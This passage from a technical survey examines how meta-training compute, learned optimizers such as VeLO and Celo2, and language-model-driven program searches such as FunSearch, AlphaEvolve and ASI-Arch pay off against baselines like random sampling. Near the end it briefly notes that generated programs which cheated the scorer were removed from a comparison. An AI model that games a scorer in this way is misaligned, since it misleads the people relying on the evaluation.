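The term ∂U/∂φ is the direct effect on this update. The rest comes from earlier updates, which would have left the model with different weights. After T updates, the meta-gradient is

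dL/dφ = (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dφ)

Every update multiplies the influence of earlier ones by ∂U/∂θ. If that factor is 0.9, an update's influence shrinks to 12% after 20 more updates and to less than a billionth after 200. If it is 1.1, the influence grows by a factor of about 7 after 20 updates and 190 million after 200. Over a long run, the meta-gradient can therefore be almost zero in some directions and enormous in others.

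Memory is the other obstacle. The calculation runs backwards through the updates, so the computer must either store or recompute what happened in each one. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual compromise of saving only the weights and the optimizer's running averages after each update and recomputing everything else. Even then, a model with 300 million weights, trained with Adam at 32-bit precision, needs 3.6 gigabytes per saved update, or 72 gigabytes for 20. Computation also grows in proportion to the number of updates.

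Kemaev and colleagues reorganised the calculation, which typically cut the temporary memory for recomputation by about 75%, and by more than 90% at best. The median saving in running time was 12%. Their main tests covered only two to eight updates, and the memory needed for saved weights still grows with each added update.

DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind project in which hundreds of agents train under one shared rule, differentiates through 20 updates at a time, according to its 2025 article in *Nature*. To save memory, Oh and colleagues used a reorganised calculation and stored some numbers at lower precision, among other methods. Twenty updates are a tiny part of each agent's training, which lasted between 20 and 200 million game steps.

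### What a short window misses

When a model trains on noisy batches, smaller steps lower the loss straight away because the weights jitter less around their best values. Larger steps lower it more in the long run because they make faster progress in directions where the loss slopes only gently. A window of a few updates captures the immediate benefit of small steps but is too short to show how they slow later progress.

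*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) shows that more meta-training can make an optimizer worse when the training windows are very short. In its example, Adam's step size for a small digit-recognition network started near its best value, but meta-training pushed it down, and the loss rose. The summed gradients of the short windows tended to point the opposite way from the gradient of the whole run.

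The window length needed depends on the problem. In a toy example from *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021), windows of 1 and 10 updates failed, but a window of 100 moved the parameter in the right direction. Removing the bias does not always help much. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021), differentiating through the whole run substantially improved results on some simple datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. These results don't show whether 20 updates are enough for agents that play games.

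Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through the updates at all. The computer shifts the rule's numbers by a small random amount ε, trains a model, shifts them by −ε instead, and trains another. The difference in loss gives an estimate of the meta-gradient,

ε · [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] / (2σ²)

where σ is the typical size of a shift. This takes little memory and can cover a whole training run, but one pair of runs tests only one random direction. The estimate becomes useful only after averaging over many pairs, which many machines can run at once. Persistent evolution strategies, the method from the 2021 paper with the toy example, divide each run into windows and keep track of the shifts from earlier windows. The rule can then change many times during a run without the bias of short windows.

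### More games or more steps

An earlier method, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), learned its update rule on simple tasks such as grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares. DiscoRL learned its rule on full video games. The rule is a network that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and returns targets for the agent's outputs. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so meta-training can determine what agents should learn to predict.

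Oh and colleagues trained their first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, using 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours. For Disco103, they added the ProcGen and DMLab-30 game collections and used 2,048 cores for 60 hours. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) separates this compute from the compute used to test the finished rule, which anyone can now download. Oh and colleagues found that their rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, even when training agents with many more weights than the agents used in discovery.

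The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion steps altogether. The published Atari tests train each agent for 200 million steps, so discovery needed as much experience per game as three ordinary runs, though meta-gradients made each step take more compute. More training on the same games apparently did not produce a better rule. We cannot infer from this one figure how quickly the rule had been improving before then, or what half the budget would have achieved.

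According to the *Nature* article, the more games the update rule had trained on, the better agents did on unseen ProcGen games. A rule trained on 57 grid-world tasks did much worse than one trained on 57 Atari games, which suggests that the kind of task matters as well as the number.

The step from Disco57 to Disco103 is harder to interpret because it raised both the number of games, by a factor of 1.8, and the core-hours, by a factor of 1.9. Compute per game stayed nearly the same, at about 1,150 core-hours for Disco57 and 1,190 for Disco103. Any difference between the rules could come from the new games or from the added compute. Training on 103 games with Disco57's total budget, or on 57 games with Disco103's, would separate the two effects.

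*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) ran DiscoRL's procedure with far less compute, about 616 GPU-hours. It trained the rule on 16 artificial games made from random neural networks. Each game's state is a list of 32 numbers. One random network calculates the next state from the agent's action, and two others determine the reward. Meta-training took 224.8 million steps, about 1/150 of the experience used for Disco57's best rule.

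The finished rule did better than its starting version on all 26 test games: the 16 training games, four artificial games not used in training, and six games designed by people. The starting version was easy to beat, because on the artificial games agents using it played about as badly as agents choosing actions at random. DQN beat the finished rule on 25 of the 26 games.

The rule transferred well to new artificial games. On the four not used in meta-training, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, similar to the 88% to 98% it closed on different groups of training games. On the six human-designed games, it closed only 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. A lack of variety in the training games therefore looks like the bigger problem, but Gaspard points out that too little meta-training could also explain the remaining gap, and there was only one meta-training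 run.

Even Disco103 lost to DQN on four of those six games. Gaspard's agents were small networks that took lists of numbers as input and trained for 4 million steps, whereas DiscoRL's agents took images and trained for much longer. The large budget did not produce a rule that works equally well for every kind of agent.

### Four thousand TPU-months for one optimizer

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) carried out the largest meta-training run for an optimizer in *VeLO*. It used about 4,000 TPU-months (roughly 2.9 million TPU-hours) on 1,000 to 4,000 chips over about four weeks. They used evolution strategies and trained every model to completion, because they wanted to minimize the final loss rather than the average loss during training. The tasks involved training many kinds of small network, including image classifiers and language models, with random variations in size, data and precision.

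On half of 83 small test tasks like these, VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned step size, and on 14% it was more than 16 times as fast. With a single run per task, it also beat NAdamW, a relative of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks, even though NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials for each. VeLO clearly beat an earlier learned optimizer that had used about a hundredth of the compute. But VeLO also had a new architecture and was meta-trained on a thousand times as many tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the returns to compute.

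VeLO performed worse outside the range of its meta-training tasks. Very few of those tasks had as many as 25 million weights, and VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers above about 500 million. A language model with 8 billion weights trained unstably with VeLO and did worse than it would have with an untuned standard optimizer. Meta-training runs lasted up to 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 later. In one chemistry task, VeLO was far ahead of the usual optimizer at 150,000 steps, but its performance declined, in absolute as well as relative terms, once the run reached 200,000.

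These limits make it hard for VeLO to save as much compute as its meta-training used. If an hour of training with VeLO replaces four hours with Adam, each run saves three hours, and it would take about a million such runs to make up for meta-training. Counting the tuning runs that users avoid would lower that number. A few very large training runs could save the same amount much faster, but VeLO did badly on such runs.

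Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared the learned optimizer VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, using default settings for the latter, on four larger tasks from the MLCommons benchmark. They measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target and combined the results into a score, where 1 means fastest on every task. For targets on the training data, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. For targets on validation data, VeLO scored 0.71 and the best hand-designed optimizer 0.49.

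VeLO also turned out to need tuning. Users must enter the planned number of steps, and this choice could decide whether a run succeeded. On one task, VeLO reached the training target in time only when Rezk and colleagues set this number to 75% of the steps that fit within the time limit, and on another only when they set it to 100%.

The study questions whether the investment was worthwhile, and suggests that VeLO did well on validation data partly because it trained less thoroughly and so overfitted less. That may be right, but most users care more about validation results than about training loss. The study's results are mixed on VeLO's speed and more damaging to the claim that it works anywhere without tuning. Four tasks are too few to show how often VeLO would help.

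### Similar results from a few GPU-hours

Later work used less compute for meta-training and focused more on the optimizer's design. µLO (2024) changed how updates scale with a model's size. Celo (2025) took only 24 GPU-hours to meta-train but performed somewhat worse than VeLO. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) took 4.5 GPU-hours, roughly 1/650,000 of VeLO's chip-hours. Its meta-training used four tasks with 8 × 8 pixel images, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The resulting optimizer trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights stably and reached a lower loss than VeLO or AdamW.

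The design explains much of this success. When Moudgil and colleagues tested variants on a language model with 30 million weights, the chosen version reached a loss of 3.81. Removing the random rescaling of the meta-training tasks, which makes four tasks behave like many, raised the loss to 4.42. Removing the step that gives every update a standard size raised it to 3.96. Halving the width of the optimizer's network raised it to 4.13, and doubling the width raised it to 3.86.

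Some of Celo2's performance comes from human design. It borrows a calculation from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer that evens out an update's strength in different directions, and it uses AdamW for some weights. On a model with 124 million weights, Celo2's best version ended with almost the same loss as Muon (3.3559 versus 3.3564). Users must also tune Celo2's step size, whereas VeLO sets its own automatically. The 4.5 GPU-hours don't include meta-training the rejected variants or testing them on language models.

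Which part of a training run is used for meta-training can matter as much as the total amount of meta-training. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, noticed that meta-training usually starts every run from random weights, so it spends much of its compute on early steps that the optimizer soon learns to handle well. Their method, ELO, saves the model at the point where its loss was lowest and starts 80% of later runs from a saved model. This change alone made meta-training unstable, so they had the optimizer imitate AdamW or Muon at first and gradually take over.

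All versions took less than 7 hours on an H100 GPU. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of two kinds of image model trained with each optimizer.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| Simple learned optimizer with ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |

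ELO raised the simple optimizer's accuracy on the Vision Transformer by 43 points but added only about half a point to Celo2, which was already well designed. Some of the gain comes from imitating a good hand-designed optimizer rather than from covering later steps. Celo2 with ELO beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion weights.

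Huang and colleagues lacked the resources for large-scale meta-training, which they believe is crucial for wider use. Moudgil and colleagues did not try to scale up either. VeLO's poor results on large models show that a huge budget cannot make up for meta-training tasks that are too small and a design that does not transfer. We can't tell from these results how much a better design would gain from the same budget.

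### Transfer compared with other methods

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways to find an update rule, including training a network, on game-playing and robot-control tasks. Another method, distillation, trains a new network to copy an already learned rule, or fits a formula to it, using made-up inputs instead of more game-playing. A language model can also propose rules as code.

| Method | Experience needed | Meta-training time | Suitability for complex rules |
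|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network | high | slow | best |
| Copying it into a network of the same size | no extra | slow | good |
| Fitting a formula to it | no extra | medium to slow | bad |
| Proposals from a language model | low | fast | medium |

The networks tended to do best on the tasks they were trained on, and simpler rules sometimes transferred better to new tasks. The language model's proposals for a rule that limits how far an agent's behaviour changes in one update did worst on the training tasks and best on new ones. These proposals stayed close to the standard algorithm the search had started from. Copying a trained network into another of the same size also improved transfer in some cases, perhaps because the copy overfitted less than the original.

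The result reversed for an optimizer with many unusual inputs, such as how active each unit of the agent's network is. The trained network worked, but the fitted formulas and the language model's proposals failed badly. When this optimizer was given a memory of earlier updates, the trained network again did well on the tasks it was trained on, but a proposal very similar to Adam did better on new ones. Goldie and colleagues ran meta-training only once per rule, and they tuned step sizes separately for each environment for the proposed optimizers but not for the trained networks.

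## Do language models as proposers change the returns?

Random mutation wastes many of a search's candidates on programs that fail or duplicate earlier ones. A language model has been trained on a lot of working code, so most of its edits run and many make sense. That should get a search to a good result sooner, but it is harder to establish whether it also leads to a better final result.

### From a million samples to a few hundred

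*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a system for problems where a computer can score an answer quickly. One example is the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, three positions wide in each dimension, with no three points in a line. A person writes a scoring function and a program skeleton with one part missing. For the cap set problem, the missing part is a function that ranks the points, and the skeleton adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line.

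In each cycle, FunSearch picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, then prompts the language model, whose weights never change, to write the next version. It runs the new program, discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. Several populations of programs evolve separately. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worst half of these populations and restarts each from a copy of a top program in one of the surviving populations.

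FunSearch needed about a million samples to get its results, which included a set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better, slower one.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) runs the same loop with newer models, a fast one to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to produce better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison in which FunSearch uses millions of samples and AlphaEvolve uses thousands. FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of code, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one CPU. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines, and its tests can run for hours on accelerators. The smaller number of samples matters a lot for learning algorithms, because giving a million candidates an hour of training each would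 take 36 times the compute of Primer's search.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) beat AlphaEvolve's result on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, after testing only 150 programs. To avoid testing near-copies, the system compares each new program with the stored ones, and if the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. One of its rules for choosing parents multiplies a quality score by 1/(1 + number of offspring), so a program with nine offspring gets a tenth of the weight of an equally good one with none. The system also learns during the run which of several language models produces the biggest improvements, and calls that one more often.

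These counts come from different problems, so the fall from a million to 150 is not a measured gain in efficiency. *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) can be compared with FunSearch on the same problem. It found the 512-point set in three of five runs, compared with 4 of 140 for FunSearch, and typically got good results with fewer than 20,000 calls to a language model. But one call can yield many programs to test, because the model marks parts of each program as adjustable and lists alternatives for them. One such program had about 10¹⁵ versions, and an ordinary search then tests some of them without calling the model again.

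AlphaEvolve does something similar in mathematics. Each of its programs is a search that runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and may try millions of constructions. Both systems therefore need fewer model calls, partly because they do more testing per call. A search for optimizers can't easily do the same, because each version of the optimizer needs its own training run.

### What a higher density does to the curve

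The fraction of candidates that succeed depends on what proposes them. If a language model makes successes a thousand times as common, a search needs to try about a thousandth as many candidates to find one.

A proposer that only makes high-scoring candidates more common shifts the curve of returns without changing its shape. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a new proposer makes every very high score a thousand times as common. Its best of 100 candidates should match the old proposer's best of 100,000, which is 4.38 standard deviations above the old average instead of 2.51. But going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for the old proposer. A better proposer therefore starts higher but gains less from each tenfold increase in candidates, unless it can also build on what the search has found.

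Using language models as proposers can often change the returns. One of AlphaEvolve's methods for finding faster ways to multiply matrices took 15 mutations to develop, with changes to the optimizer, the starting weights and the loss function.

### Ten rounds of ideas about training

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran such a loop on two problems in training language models. The first was to improve the pre-training of a model with 124 million weights. Each test ran for 25 minutes on eight H100 chips, and the score was the reciprocal of the final validation loss. The second was to improve post-training, in which an existing model with 1.5 billion weights learns to solve mathematics problems. The search started from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards an answer for being better than others to the same question.

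The language model first writes an idea in plain English. It then writes ten versions of the code change in parallel, with up to two rounds of corrections, and the system runs the first version that fits into the existing code. The first batch contains only new ideas. In the second, half the ideas are variants of earlier ones that beat the baseline, and half are meant to differ from all earlier ideas. The share of variants then rises from batch to batch. Each search had ten batches, with 80 ideas per batch for pre-training and 50 for post-training. A pre-training search would use about 2,700 GPU-hours if every test ran to the end.

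| | Pre-training: time to reach the target loss | Post-training: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 35.9 minutes | 48.0% |
| Best result of the search | 19.7 minutes | 69.4% |
| Best human result | 2.1 minutes | 68.8% |

The human result for post-training is the best from a Stanford class that was assigned the same task. The search's winner beat it by only 0.6 points, which doesn't mean much because the search chose that winner from hundreds of ideas by accuracy on the same validation problems. The winner's gain of 21 points over the starting version is far too large to be luck. Si and colleagues did not test whether their winners also help larger models or work on other data.

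Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the 69.4% solution in its third batch, after at most 150 ideas, and none of the remaining 350 did better. It reached this solution by tuning the settings of a simpler update, without two of GRPO's usual corrections, after that update had worked better in this setup. About 41% of its post-training ideas changed only settings, compared with about 4% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 5% for GPT-5.

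Only Opus kept improving with more rounds on both problems, while Sonnet and GPT-5 tended to level off early. In pre-training, where the starting loss was 3.255, the best of 50 separate ideas from Opus reached 3.237. Its search reached 3.141 in the tenth batch by combining architecture changes, tuned settings and an average of saved models. The search used feedback on the results and tried 16 times as many ideas, and its gain was six times as large. GPT-5 ended at 3.170 and Sonnet at 3.208. In post-training, however, Opus finished at 61.6%, well behind Sonnet, so its continued improvement did not give it the better result at that budget.

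The human record in pre-training was a 17-fold speedup, while the search achieved a 1.8-fold speedup. The comparison is a little unfair because the search optimized the loss after 25 minutes rather than the time to a target. Even so, the search space still contained much better solutions when GPT-5 and Sonnet stalled, so the limit was the proposer or how the search used it.

Si and colleagues also compared evolution with best-of-N over the first three batches, using GPT-5 on the pre-training task. The two performed about equally in the first batch, and evolution was clearly ahead from the second batch on. Both methods had the same number of ideas but not quite equal compute, since evolution's prompts are longer.

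### Training the proposer

Evolutionary search leaves the language model unchanged and changes only its input. Si and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to write ideas that score well, as Zoph and Le had trained their controller. The run for pre-training ideas lasted 68 rounds, with 128 ideas in each. If every test ran to full length, the tests would take about 29,000 GPU-hours, eleven times as many as one evolutionary search.

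The average score rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. Ideas that failed to run counted as zero, so most of the rise probably came from fewer failures. If working ideas scored about the same as the starting version (0.307), an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would raise the average by this much.

The model had learned to favour simple, low-risk changes. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas either swapped one normalisation layer for another or averaged saved models, and by the end 119 did. The model also reasoned more briefly before answering, probably because ideas from longer reasoning were more complex and failed more often.

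Training raised the share of proposed ideas that work at all. But for a search that keeps only its best result, a proposer that fails half the time and occasionally produces an excellent idea is more useful than one that always produces decent ideas. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped.

### A straight line of discoveries

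Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used language models to search for new kinds of linear attention. Their system, ASI-Arch, started from DeltaNet, a human design. One agent proposes an architecture and writes the code, another trains it and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result for later rounds. The system can also search about 150 notes on human-written papers. It trained 1,773 candidates with 20 million weights each, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per candidate.

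Of these, 1,350 (76%) beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. That share is far higher than the one in ten million that Real and colleagues measured for linear regression, but beating the starting design is an easier test. The team retested about 150 at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art.

Xu and colleagues plot the running total of these 105 against the number of experiments. The line is nearly straight, and they conclude that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But the plot counts designs that score above a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how the best score changes. The line would also be straight if the system learned nothing and every candidate had the same 6% chance of passing the threshold. If scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the second half of the 1,773 experiments would double the count but raise the expected best score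 only from 3.2 to 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the proposals were getting better, the line should bend upwards.

The count would presumably also have been higher if the team had retested more than 150 of the 1,350.

The score that guided the search rose quickly over the first 400 candidates and slowed after about 900. It averaged the gain in loss, the gain on benchmarks, and a language model's opinion of the design. Xu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a formula that compresses large gains into small differences in score, and report that the loss and benchmark results of the top 50 designs kept improving. About 78% of the winners found after the first 900 candidates had a parent among those 900. The team sees this as good use of earlier work, but it could also mean that the later designs seldom led to anything better.

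Gains in the final test were modest. The team trained five finalists with 1.3 billion weights each, and the best averaged 0.97 points above DeltaNet on 14 accuracy tests, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human design. The five averaged gains of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search but only 0.29 on new ones. They also needed more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly, so some of the remaining gain might disappear if the models were given equal training time instead of equal data.

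How the system uses its language model affects the density. ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system, each made 120 attempts with the same model. ASI-Arch produced a valid result in 37% of its attempts, compared with 8% for OpenEvolve. ASI-Arch's best candidate improved the training loss by 6.4% and OpenEvolve's by 0.9%. Some of the difference in improvement comes from picking the best of about 45 valid designs instead of the best of about 10.

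### Twenty small improvements

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, published a much simpler loop called autoresearch. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains for five minutes, keeps the change only if the result improved, and repeats. Fortune (2026) reports that he left it running for two days. In about 700 experiments the agent found 20 improvements, which together made training a larger model 11% faster.

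That is one success in 35 tries, with an average gain of about half a percent. The effect of changes that small is easy to mismeasure in a single five-minute run, so some of the 20 may have been lucky. The test on a larger model measured all of them together, so it is better evidence than the 20 separate results.

In *Auto-research*, the blogger adlrocha describes a session in which an agent worked for 10.5 hours on an H100 and improved the score by 2.82%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size. Smaller batches allow more updates in the five-minute test, so this change may suit the test better than a long training run. The agent also found that the code applied no regularisation, a standard safeguard against overfitting, to one group of weights. Skilled people had worked on the code for months without fixing this.

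### Paying for proposals

When mutations were random, proposing a candidate used almost no compute. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a search in which proposing uses more than a negligible amount. The search was for better versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which picks a move by simulating many possible continuations. It evolved two kinds of program side by side, general rules for exploring the continuations and separate hints for each of 50 games.

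One run tested about 6,400 programs. The language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, generated 550 million tokens, or 86,000 per program, including its reasoning and its repairs of faulty code. At list prices, this cost about $5,400 per run, or 84 cents per program. That figure excludes the cost of the computers that ran the games and any spending after the search found its winning program. A team that couldn't know when to stop would pay more.

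The share of the total cost that goes to an 84-cent proposal depends on the test. One of the pre-training tests by Si and colleagues takes 3.3 hours of H100 time. If an H100 cost $2 an hour, the test would cost $6.70 and the proposal would be about a ninth of the total. For a five-minute test on one chip, the proposal would be most of the total.

The evolved rules carried over well to new games. In five separate runs, the winning rules ranked above PUCT, the standard rule they started from, in an average of 65% of the training games, 62% of 19 other games and 70% of 360 computer-generated ones. In a simplified form of poker, one set of evolved rules with 100 simulations per move was harder to exploit than PUCT with 1,000. But when trained neural networks evaluated the positions, the evolved rules were no better than PUCT, at 53% with a margin of error that includes 50%. Programs built for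 a single game, such as chess engines, beat the evolved players almost every time at medium strength and above. The team concludes that better search rules can't make up for poor evaluation of positions.

In Connect Four, Hex and Gomoku, PUCT soon beat the first opponents so reliably that no candidate could show an improvement. Whenever this happened, the system made the current champion the new opponent. The share of usable results in these games rose from zero before that change to between 85% and 91% afterwards.

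Some useful algorithms can be tested without a training run. AlphaEvolve sped up one matrix calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, which limits how much time further speed-ups can save. This is also a case of a language model improving the training of its successors.

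### Better models: a head start or a higher ceiling?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that the choice of model made little difference to FunSearch. Zhai and colleagues tested this with six models on a problem in graph theory, counting the calls each needed to match the best known answer. Five models matched it in every run, averaging between 796 and 2,071 calls, and a code model with only 7 billion weights needed the fewest. The sixth, with 8 billion weights, never matched it, because it often failed to follow the instructions. Each model had only three runs, and one model's runs ranged from 736 to 4,199 calls, so differences of a factor of two could be due to chance. The experiment also measured only how quickly the models reached a known answer, so it could not show which of them might find a better one.

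Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with a cheaper one that cost roughly 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, so it still cost far less overall. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

Both results make sense if a solution takes several steps. Suppose it takes four, and the strong model proposes each next step once in 50 tries and the weak one once in 100. The weak model then needs 400 tries on average instead of 200. But if the weak model proposes one of the steps only once in a million tries, its curve will go flat at that step, which in practice is a ceiling. The number of tries the same two models need can therefore differ by a factor of two on one problem and by far more on another.

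If a weak model needs twice as many proposals as a strong one, it also needs twice as many tests, so even a factor of two matters when tests take a lot of compute. At the prices Georgiev and colleagues give, the strong model is cheaper overall when a test costs more than about 90% of the price of a call to it. A training run on eight H100s costs well over that.

However, runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's odd suggestions added variety. Zhai and colleagues saw no benefit from mixing two models of their own. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and also did well for its cost with open-weight models.

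Language models still take most of their ideas from people. Xu and colleagues had a model classify the origins of the parts of ASI-Arch's designs, and it attributed 52% to the human literature, 38% to the system's own experiments, and 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, 7% of the parts were original and 45% came from experiments. A model could, however, replace the people who prepared the notes on the literature. With notes prepared by GPT-5.5, a shorter search reached a best score of 2.55, compared with 2.52 with the human-made notes. That difference is smaller than the one between two runs of the same setup.

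For training algorithms, the clearest sign of a higher ceiling is that Opus was still improving in pre-training when Sonnet and GPT-5 had levelled off. This evidence comes from one search per model on one task, and the models ranked differently in post-training. All three models date from 2025, so the points where they stalled are a poor guide to where the stronger models of late 2026 would stall.

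## Does guided search beat random sampling at equal compute?

A search that tests hundreds of variants of a good algorithm will usually find a better one, even if it learns nothing from earlier results. To check whether learning helps, researchers compare the search with random sampling from the same search space, using the same test and the same compute. If random sampling does as well, the gain came from the search space, the starting point or the number of tries. Guided search has won some of these comparisons. Evolution clearly beat random search in AutoML-Zero, and Si and colleagues found it ahead of best-of-N from the second batch of ideas onward. But many well-known searches were compared with only a weak control.

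### Random search over architectures

Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random architecture, and Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 24. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, strengthened random search with early stopping. They drew more than 700 architectures from DARTS's search space and kept the best quarter in each round, training none for more than 300 passes over the data.

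| Method | GPU-days | Average CIFAR-10 error | Best training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' random search | 4 | 3.29% | not reported |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% | 2.85% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% | 2.71% |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% | 2.62% |

Li and Talwalkar highlight the 2.85% error from random search with early stopping because it is slightly below the 2.89% published for ENAS. The 2.85% is the best of ten training runs of the winning architecture, which averaged 3.03%. DARTS had lower error on both its best run and its average. With early stopping and about twice the compute, random search closed half the gap between the older random search and DARTS.

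Their other method trained one set of shared weights, as ENAS does, but picked the architecture for each batch at random instead of using a controller. It then scored 5,000 random architectures with those weights. The best architecture from four trials had an average error of 2.85%, close to DARTS. Much of the advantage of methods like DARTS therefore seems to come from testing candidates with shared weights, which takes little compute, rather than from how they choose candidates.

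However, Li and Talwalkar tried several settings for the shared network before reaching this result, and the 9.7 GPU-days exclude that tuning. When they repeated the whole search five more times, the average error over all six runs was 2.92%. On a language-modelling task, the same method reached a perplexity of 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in the next, while DARTS reached 55.9, so a comparison based on one run could have favored either method.

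Li and Talwalkar suggest measuring a search method by how many times as much compute random search would need to match it. On NAS-Bench-101, random search needed about five times as much compute to match evolution.

### A narrow range of architectures

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an easier test. They ran eight search methods on five image datasets and compared the resulting networks with the average random architecture from the same search space, trained in the same way. Any useful search should beat this average, since even picking the better of two random architectures does. But in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched networks were worse. Twelve of these were on the four datasets other than CIFAR-10, perhaps because developers had tuned their methods on CIFAR-10. Each comparison used only eight searches and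 eight random architectures, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

The largest gain from guided search over random sampling on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Changing the training recipe for random architectures changed accuracy by more than three points. The best recipe trained wider networks for longer and altered the training images more heavily. With that recipe, one of eight random architectures reached 98.15% accuracy, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

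DARTS's search space also left little room for search to improve accuracy. When Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from it, the average accuracy was 97.03%, the worst was 96.18% and the best was 97.56%. Training the same architecture with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, so some of this spread is noise. Replacing the usual operations with a deliberately poor set lowered the average by only 0.18 points. The hand-designed layout, which every candidate shares, probably accounts for most of the accuracy.

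These random architectures had an average error of 2.97%, slightly better than the 3.03% from Li and Talwalkar's search with early stopping, which suggests that the two set-ups differ. Li and Talwalkar let their search leave connections empty, and the architecture it selected had only 2.2 million weights, compared with 3.3 million for DARTS. They suspect that ruling out empty connections would have improved their results.

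### Counting tokens instead of proposals

When a language model writes the candidates, a guided proposal takes more compute than an independent one, because its prompt contains earlier programs as well as the task description. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using logs from 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three evolutionary systems. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task from the same model, gpt-5-mini.

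Two of the tasks are geometric: packing circles into a square, and placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle (the Heilbronn problem). The other three are about running computer systems: serving language models (PRISM), sending data to several destinations cheaply (Cloudcast) and scheduling database transactions.

An evolved proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, so comparing equal numbers of proposals gives evolution about six times the compute. The table shows evolution's lead at equal token counts, after the team removed programs that cheated the scorer. The last column shows how much independent sampling gained from its last doubling.

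| Task | Tokens per proposal, relative to a sample | Evolution's lead at equal tokens | Gain from doubling the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 23% to 28% | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | −1% to 5% | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1% to 4% | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 2% to 4% | 0.44% |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 0% | 0.38% |

Evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations and was slightly behind in one. The three larger wins were all on the Heilbronn problem.

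With cheating programs removed, evolution's average lead over independent sampling was 9% at equal proposals and 7% at equal tokens. Comparing at equal tokens gave independent sampling six times as many attempts, but this helped it only a little because its returns diminish steeply.

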